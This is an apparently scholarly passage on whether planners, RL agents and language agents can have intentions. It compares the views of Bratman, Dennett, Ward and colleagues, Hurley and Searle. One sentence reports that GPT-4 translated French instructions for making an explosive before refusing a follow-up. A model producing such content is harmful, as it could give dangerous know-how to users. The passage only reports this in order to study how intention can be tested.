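*A self-organizing neural network architecture for intentional planning* (Subagdja and Tan, 2009) starts with an agent model that relies on explicit symbolic descriptions and combines it with a kind of neural network that is good at learning and recognising patterns. New techniques let the network process sequences and hierarchies, which it needs to handle plans that contain subplans. Subagdja and Tan say the model "bridges the dichotomy of symbolic and non-symbolic representation". It keeps more symbolic structure than the painting robot, which makes it more useful for complex plans but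 also easier to dismiss as a symbol system implemented in a network. In related work, Tan, Feng and Ong combined intentions with reinforcement learning (training by reward), and their agent learned plans efficiently in a minefield-crossing task.

### Does intention come before planning?

*Plans, Planning, and Intention*, an anonymised abstract for a 2026 conference, uses reinforcement learning to challenge the order of events in Bratman's account. According to the abstract, Bratman claims that forming an intention ends deliberation and precedes planning, and that it switches the agent from thinking about ends to thinking about means. The abstract defines planning as using a model of the environment to simulate the outcomes of future decisions. An agent that plans this way chooses ends and means together, because the expected value of pursuing an end depends on the available means.

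For example, a robot could go for a package worth 10 behind a door that opens half the time, or one worth 6 behind a door that opens nine times in ten. The expected values are 5 and 5.4, so it goes for the less valuable package. It considers the means while choosing the end, rather than choosing the end first. The abstract cites two-stage choice experiments, in which the first choice affects which options are likely to come up in the second. First choices there often reflect both those probabilities and the later rewards, which suggests that the agents simulate ahead.

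Bratman could accept all of this. The robot may compare the doors before it settles on a package, but it then still has to work out how to grip the package and where to put it down. An intention can end one round of deliberation and start the next, even if the first round already considered some of the means. The abstract already addresses this point by saying that simulation can work at several levels of detail, with small movements grouped into larger units called options. But a simulation that treats "get a drink" as one unit can leave the exact arm movements for later, as Bratman's partial plans do. An option in reinforcement learning also has a stopping condition, and the agent normally continues until that condition is met, which is a modest form of commitment.

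Rao and Georgeff, in *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, show how an agent can combine weighing outcomes with forming intentions. In their example, a politician, Phil, must decide whether to commission an opinion poll, and whether to run for the Senate or keep a safe seat in the House. He values losing a Senate race at 100, keeping the House seat at 200 and winning the Senate at 300. Phil uses a decision tree, with the probability of each result, to compare courses of action, considering ends and means together, and then commits to the best. That intention raises further decisions and rules out conflicting options.

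Another part of the reply is that simulation can take a lot of computation. Pollack and Ringuette pointed out that if deliberation is very simple, a separate filter may be redundant. A laboratory task with a few choices in two stages is nearly that simple, so it is a poor place to look for the benefits of intentions. Evidence that people keep recalculating open-ended plans, such as a holiday or a career, would be a bigger problem for Bratman. The objection succeeds against anyone who thinks that agents fix their ends without considering the means, but Bratman's account doesn't need that claim.

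### Agents that replan at every step

When a planner with a learned model repeats its search, the goal stays the same only because a person set it and the program cannot reconsider it. Nothing protects the plan in this way. The robot may work out twenty steps, carry out the first and discard the other nineteen. Those nineteen steps resemble the student's expectation of falling asleep, because they predict what the robot will do without influencing its next decision.

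Such a robot can still appear to stick to a plan. Suppose it has two routes with costs of 10 and 10.1, and its estimates can be wrong by 0.2. While it stands still, it may keep changing its mind. But one step along the first route might change the costs to 9 and 11.1, and the errors are then too small to change its choice. The robot's progress keeps it on the route, as a commitment would. This doesn't work if the planner can't detect the progress. A robot waiting for a lift, when it could use a ramp instead, might leave just before the lift arrives.

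A designer could add commitment by making the agent keep its old plan unless a new one is better by some margin, much like the threshold in Tileworld. The Sokoban network sometimes kept to its plan when researchers opened a shortcut. It may have learned something similar, or it may have failed to find the shortcut.

### A plan in a file

A language agent is a language model that a program runs repeatedly, usually with tools such as web search or a code editor. Many such agents keep their plan as text in a file, which remains available after the model's earlier input is gone. Storing the plan does not by itself commit the agent to it, because the model can rewrite the file for no good reason, misread it or never open it. If the agent is committed to the plan, the commitment lies in how the whole system uses the file, including the program that gives the file to the model at each step and the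 model's tendency to follow it. Agre and Chapman's comparison of plans with advice fits this case well, since the model has to interpret the text each time.

Van Zee and colleagues wrote about agents in general, but their imaginary household robot, Bobby, shows what could go wrong with such a file. The first version of Bobby gives priority to the newest request. It sets out to buy beer, turns back to clean the house, then stops cleaning to clear snow off a car. The second version leaves everything until the last moment and arrives at the shop after closing time. The third can schedule tasks but not reschedule them, so a cleaning job takes up the time for shopping and there is no dinner. A language agent that only adds each request to a list could fail in any of these ways.

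Their solution, which develops an idea of Yoav Shoham's, is to keep intentions in a database separate from the planner. Each intention consists of an action and a time, and the agent must believe it can carry out all its intended actions together. It may assume an action's preconditions will hold without knowing how they will be met, but it must not believe they will fail. The database also distinguishes ordinary beliefs from those that depend on an intention, such as the belief that there will be food to cook after a shopping trip. If the agent drops the trip, it must drop that belief too. An ordinary text file doesn't track this dependence, so a note that the ingredients will be in the fridge by three could mislead the agent long after it has cancelled the trip.

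Even a coherent set of intentions can be a bad one. Suppose Bobby intends to buy food and cleaning equipment but can't afford both, and the only way to get enough money between the two purchases is to rob a bank. The intentions are coherent because the robbery would make both purchases possible, and the database may imply that Bobby will commit it, however much Bobby wants to avoid it. Checking intentions for conflicts therefore can't replace judging which means are acceptable.

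As with written reasoning, researchers could test how much the file matters by editing it. If they replace "room B" with "room C" and the agent goes to room C, the file guides its actions. If the agent then notices some cups but leaves them until it has delivered the package, it is also protecting the intention. If the agent still goes to room B, it must be getting its destination from somewhere else, perhaps from earlier text that the model can still read.

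## What a machine would need in order to have intentions

Suppose a language agent goes to room C after researchers edit its plan file, and leaves the cups alone until it has delivered the package. Philosophers would still disagree about whether it intends to deliver the package. Some would consider the behaviour sufficient for intention. Others would ask which state inside the agent produced the behaviour, or whether that state means anything to the agent.

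### Intentions as patterns in behaviour

Daniel Dennett's view requires the least of a machine's internal workings. Someone playing against a chess program could in principle predict its next move from the physics of the computer or the design of the program. In practice it is easier to assume that the program wants to protect its queen and believes that a bishop is in danger. Dennett called this approach the intentional stance. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) recounts the chess example and treats the stance as a practical tool that implies nothing about what the system is really like. Some of Dennett's remarks support this reading. In a passage quoted in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), he calls some computers intentional systems whether or not they can have thoughts or desires. But *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini,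 2025) quotes a bolder statement, that any system whose behaviour the stance predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". Only the bolder version sets a condition for a machine to meet, which is that the stance predicts its behaviour well.

The best argument for this view is that the intentional stance reveals patterns that a physical description misses. Someone who knows that the robot is trying to get the package can predict that it will go to the key from any corner of room A, even if a wheel slips or somebody has moved a chair. An observer who calculated every motor current could predict each trip but would miss what the trips have in common. Dennett makes the point with a Martian who charts physical paths in detail but, without the stance, would see an ordinary person's successful prediction as a marvel. In the same passage, quoted in *The intentional stance*, he holds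 that talk of beliefs, desires and intentions describes patterns that persist through such physical disturbances.

The view seems to attribute intentions to too many things, since somebody could predict a thermometer by assuming that it wants to show the right temperature. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, Dennett's answer is that the stance has to explain a system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. That excludes the thermometer, but it makes intention depend on what else the observer knows. An engineer who can trace every step of STRIPS gains little from the stance, while a visitor watching the robot gains a lot. It would be odd if the robot intended to fetch the package only as far as the visitor was concerned. Dennett could reply that the pattern in the robot's behaviour is there for both of them. Gallagher (2024), in *Intentions and Representations*,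 attributes to him a similar view of representations, that they are real enough if they are useful in scientific explanations.

### The right role in any format

Gallagher also discusses a puzzle from the philosopher Kathy Wilkes. John Wilkes Booth intended to kill Lincoln. Did he also intend to fire a gun, to pull the trigger and to crook his right index finger, and are these separate intentions? Dennett can leave this open, because several descriptions may fit one pattern. Anyone who thinks intentions are particular states inside an agent has to say whether Booth had one such state or several.

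Functional views classify a machine's internal states by what they do. On these views, a state is an intention if it settles a choice, prompts a search for means, rules out conflicting plans and resists reconsideration, whether it is a sentence, a vector or a peak of activity. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine an advanced alien species making contact with people. People could plausibly know that the aliens had beliefs and desires while still being unsure whether they were conscious. The same reasoning applies to the format of internal states. If the aliens made and kept appointments, hardly anyone would deny that they had intentions after learning that their brains contained maps instead of sentences.

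It is hard to decide how much of an intention's role a state must fill to count as one. An alarm set for seven stays set without distraction, but the setting doesn't prompt a search for means or rule out other plans. Psychofunctionalism sets a much stricter test. It takes the role from a scientific theory of the human mind, so a machine might fail because it differs from people in ways that don't matter. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that language agents may fail this test, and note that critics call it chauvinistic.

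Burnston, in *Pluralistic Attitude-Explanation and the Mechanisms of Intentional Action*, questions whether even people have a single state that fills the whole role of an intention. On the standard picture, a reasoning system makes a decision, and the resulting intention determines what the motor system does. But when a monkey has several options, neurons in its premotor cortex signal more than one possible action before a cue shows which is correct. People who must start reaching before they know the target first move towards the average position of the possible targets. Burnston concludes that decisions come from a competition between possible actions, which perceptual and motor systems represent in parallel until one crosses a threshold.

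Words influence this competition but don't determine its result. For example, an intention to pet the dog fits many dogs and many ways of petting, so it can favour some movements but can't select one. Something like commitment occurs in the competition itself, since people become less sensitive to new information once an option has crossed the threshold. Burnston therefore recommends pluralism, the view that "intention" covers several kinds of state, including learned links between actions and their outcomes, sequences of images and explicit verbal reasoning, and that explanations should specify which kind is involved.

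Most of this evidence comes from choices that take seconds. Burnston suggests that imagery can extend the account to planning, as when someone pictures oatmeal and goes to the pantry instead of the refrigerator, but getting breakfast is very different from planning a holiday for next April. Still, if human intentions are spread over several mechanisms, failing to find a single "intention state" in a network is weak evidence that it has no intentions. Researchers would do better to test for each role separately. The Sokoban network even has a similar competition, between routes that suppress each other.

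### Acting in order to bring something about

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) ask why an agent acts instead of looking for a special state. In their simplest definition, an agent intends to cause a result with one action if another action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause the same result.

In their example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the payment is worth 10 to him, the garage is worth 3, and he doesn't care about the car.

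| What is guaranteed | Value of burning the garage | Value of leaving it alone | Does Bob intend this result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 10 − 3 = 7 | 0 | |
| the insurance payment | 7 | 10 | yes |
| the destruction of the car | 7 | 0 | no |

He would not burn the garage if the payment came anyway. He would still want the fire if something else were certain to destroy the car, so the loss of the car is a side effect.

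People often act for several reasons, none of which is enough by itself. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and she would keep the money if she could have only one of these benefits. The full definition therefore considers sets of results. Let π be the agent's actual policy (its rule for choosing actions), π̂ an alternative policy, U the agent's utility and Y a set of results. The main condition is:

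E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y fixed as it would be under π]

Here E is the expected value. No smaller set than Y may satisfy the condition, so Y excludes the charity's newsletter, which Alice will also receive. The definition can also limit the guarantee to particular circumstances. A video recommender that shows addictive clips intends its user to keep watching, but not when the user has fallen asleep with the app running, because that would have happened whatever it showed.

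The definition depends on the agent's beliefs and utilities, which are hard to read from a neural network. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, in which observers guarantee a result whatever the agent does and see whether it acts differently. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent is optimal under every such change to its world and chooses its actual policy over the alternative only when it is strictly better.

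The behavioural version has been applied to agents trained by reward to play CoinRun, a video game where the player has to collect a coin. One agent trained only on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. When researchers placed a coin in front of this agent, it carried on to the end as before, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end once it had a coin in front of it. By this test, only the second agent intended to get the coin, although both would look equally purposeful in an ordinary level.

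Language models are harder to test. When told to make a user say "banana", GPT-4 hinted at the fruit, stopped once the user had said the word, and kept hinting if the user said "apple" instead, as the test requires. But GPT-4 also translated French instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user. However, telling a model that a result is already guaranteed can also affect its behaviour in other ways. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have made the model recognise what the instructions were for, or changed the balance between being helpful and being harmless.

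The behavioural version also seems to count a thermostat as having intentions, because the thermostat leaves the heating off if the sun is certain to keep the room warm. Ward and colleagues accept that this version covers a very broad range of systems, and consider it more appropriate the more a system resembles a rational agent. Degrees of intention may suit such cases better than a yes or no answer. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, proposes a numerical "intention quotient" for analysing a system's behaviour after it has caused harm.

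A more important limit is that the test concerns the intention with which an agent acts, which Ward and colleagues distinguish from an intention for the future. They say their definition captures commitment because the agent chooses a whole policy at once, but this assumes that the agent will follow the policy and does not explain what makes the agent do so. For example, a robot that forgot its plan after every step could pass the test each time it moved.

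### Aboutness of the machine's own

For Searle, none of this is enough if the machine's states are about keys and doors only because people interpret them that way. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, explains Searle's distinction with two examples. Someone who thinks they see a dog in a yard has a thought about a dog, and the thought means something to that person. If there is no dog, the person is mistaken. A thermometer's reading of 22°C seems to be about the temperature, but it means nothing to the thermometer. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned rather than made a mistake.

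The best argument for this requirement is that people can easily reinterpret a program. The same STRIPS plan, for example, fitted a password and a folder as well as a key and a door. If the plan is about the door only because its users interpret it that way, the intention to open the door seems to be theirs too.

The main objection to Searle's requirement is that it gives no way to check whether a machine meets it. Freire and colleagues summarise his view that consciousness depends on physical mechanisms with the right causal powers rather than on abstract computation. If aboutness works the same way, a machine with the right physical mechanisms could have intentions, but nobody knows which mechanisms those are. Theories based on selection history offer another source of aboutness that doesn't depend on users, but it may not be enough for intention. Freire and colleagues describe Grindrod's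 argument that a language model's words are about the world because the model produces them using a mapping between its internal states and the world. They point out that even if this is right, it leaves open whether the model uses the mapping intentionally.

### Acting for reasons without concepts

Many animals seem to act for reasons although they have no language, which makes them a useful test. Hurley argues in *Making sense of animals* that an agent can have reasons of its own without general concepts or the ability to draw inferences on every subject. It does have to be able to try different means to the same end, use the same means for different ends, and make mistakes.

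Rats show the difference between such an agent and one that only reacts. A rat keeps approaching the place where food usually arrives even if approaching it now prevents the food from coming. But rats press a lever less often once pressing no longer produces food, so the pressing depends on what it achieves. Even this flexibility is limited. After rats learn to associate sugar with nausea, they immediately approach the food less, but they press the lever as much as before until they encounter the sugar again.

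Hurley calls such abilities islands of practical rationality. When a chimpanzee named Sheba pointed to one of two dishes of sweets, another chimpanzee got that dish and Sheba got the other. She kept pointing to the fuller dish, so she got fewer sweets. When the experimenter replaced the sweets with numerals, which Sheba had already learned, she immediately began choosing the smaller number. When the experimenter put the sweets back, she again pointed to the larger amount.

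The requirement about mistakes is harder to meet. A thermostat uses different outputs to reach the same temperature, but nothing makes an output the wrong means to one target instead of the right means to another. Hurley thinks that more complex control, including the ability to simulate actions, can provide this distinction if the system also has a suitable history, such as evolution, that determines what it is supposed to do. She admits she has no decisive argument for this. The first CoinRun agent shows the difficulty. When it ran past the coin, it was either failing to get the coin or succeeding in reaching the end of the level, and its history doesn't clearly settle which, because the two always went together in training.

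If Hurley is right, an intention does not require the general ability to recombine thoughts, which Fodor and Pylyshyn explained with symbols. A rat can press a lever to get food without being able to think every related thought. This removes one reason for believing that intentions must be language-like, but it doesn't show that the rat's brain contains no symbols. Hurley says her argument is about abilities, not the structure of the representations behind them. Her examples also involve actions the animal can take immediately, and the chimpanzee Sheba did better when choosing between numerals than between sweets. Symbols may well extend the range of an agent's intentions, even if simple intentions don't require them.

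### The dispute over language agents

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents already have beliefs and desires on most theories of what these are. Their main example is a group of agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent records its observations as English sentences. A language model rates the importance of each memory, draws general conclusions from the memories and writes a plan for the day, which the agent can revise as things happen. One agent started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met every resident, invited them and asked what activities they would like.

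The party explains a day of conversations that would otherwise have little in common, which satisfies Dennett's account. The agent also tends to act in ways that would make the party happen if its beliefs were true, which satisfies theories that define belief and desire by such tendencies. Fodor required internal states that have meanings and cause behaviour in roughly the way common sense expects. The agent's stored sentences do this, so Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that its language of thought is English. They accept that theories requiring conscious experience might give a different answer.

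The appeal to Fodor is less secure than it looks. The agent's sentences have meanings, but Searle would say that they get them from people who know English, just as a shopping list does. The agent's behaviour is better evidence of intention. An agent that keeps working towards a party through many conversations has at least part of what an intention requires, although one successful party doesn't show how firmly it would have kept to the plan.

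Keshet argues that language models lack the kind of agency that moral responsibility requires. A sampling step usually picks each word at random, according to the probabilities the model assigns, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Keshet holds that this variation isn't choice, because the model neither weighs the alternatives as reasons nor endorses one as its own. Generating several answers and selecting the most common one doesn't change this.

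Keshet is right that a random draw is not a choice, but a program can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable word, without changing the rest of the computation. If a model chooses anything, it does so in the computation that makes one continuation more probable than another. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, that computation included "rabbit" features that shaped a line before the model wrote it. Keshet's stronger point is that a model may defend keeping promises in one conversation and breaking them in another, without trying to reconcile the two. Intentions are supposed to last and to fit together, and researchers can test whether an agent's plans do. Responsibility may require more than intention does. Hurley's rat, for example, can press a lever in order to get food without being responsible for doing so.

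Freire and colleagues find no strong evidence that language models have the intentionality or agency that people attribute to them. People readily see purposes even in moving triangles, and users credited the simple early chatbot ELIZA with understanding. More fluent conversation could strengthen the same illusion. Carlos Montemayor denied that GPT-3 intended to communicate, because it had no communicative goals, while Attah allows models a weak kind of communicative intention, based on their freedom to select among possible outputs. Freire and colleagues doubt that a large range of possible outputs is enough.

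Their caution is reasonable when the evidence is a conversation, since training teaches models to write like people who have intentions. It is less justified when experiments change a plan and then check what the agent does. Freire and colleagues also offer the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some independence while people set its objectives and limits. The term fits many current language agents well, but it doesn't rule out intentions, since an employee can form them while pursuing somebody else's goals.

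### Four systems compared

The table applies each view's requirement to four systems. Entries marked "J" are judgements. The others follow from an experiment, the system's design or a position the named writers defend.

Nobody seems to have given the Sokoban network Ward and colleagues' test, and the CoinRun results are a reason not to assume it would pass. The robot with a learned model passes almost too easily. If it goes back to lock the door only because its goal picture shows a locked door, locking it counts as intended under the test, because the robot would not go back if the door were certain to be locked anyway.

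| Requirement | Symbolic planner (STRIPS with PLANEX) | Sokoban network | Robot with a learned model | Language agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett: treating it as rational explains its behaviour best | Partly, since tracing the operators often works as well (J) | Yes, on levels it can solve (J) | Yes, where its predictions are good (J) | Yes for beliefs and desires, according to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini; probably for intentions (J) |
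| Functional views: a state settles action, guides planning and resists reopening | Partly: the stored plan guides action, but the system never weighs whether to drop its goal (J) | Partly: a stored plan steers its moves; its resistance to reopening is uncertain (J) | Mostly no: a person fixes the goal, and the robot discards the rest of its plan after each step (J) | Depends on how it uses its plan file (J) |
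| Ward and colleagues: it would act differently if the result were guaranteed | Yes: it can skip steps whose results already hold | Uncertain (J) | Yes, even for accidental details of the goal picture (J) | Probably: GPT-4 did so in simple conversations (J) |
| Hurley: it can use different means to one end and make mistakes | Different means: yes. Mistakes: only by its programmer's standards (J) | Different means: yes, it plans around a new wall. Mistakes: probably, given its training (J) | Different means: yes. Mistakes: probably, if it learned from its own actions (J) | Different means: yes (J). Mistakes: disputed |
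| Searle: its states are about things for the system itself | No | No (J) | No (J) | No, according to Keshet |
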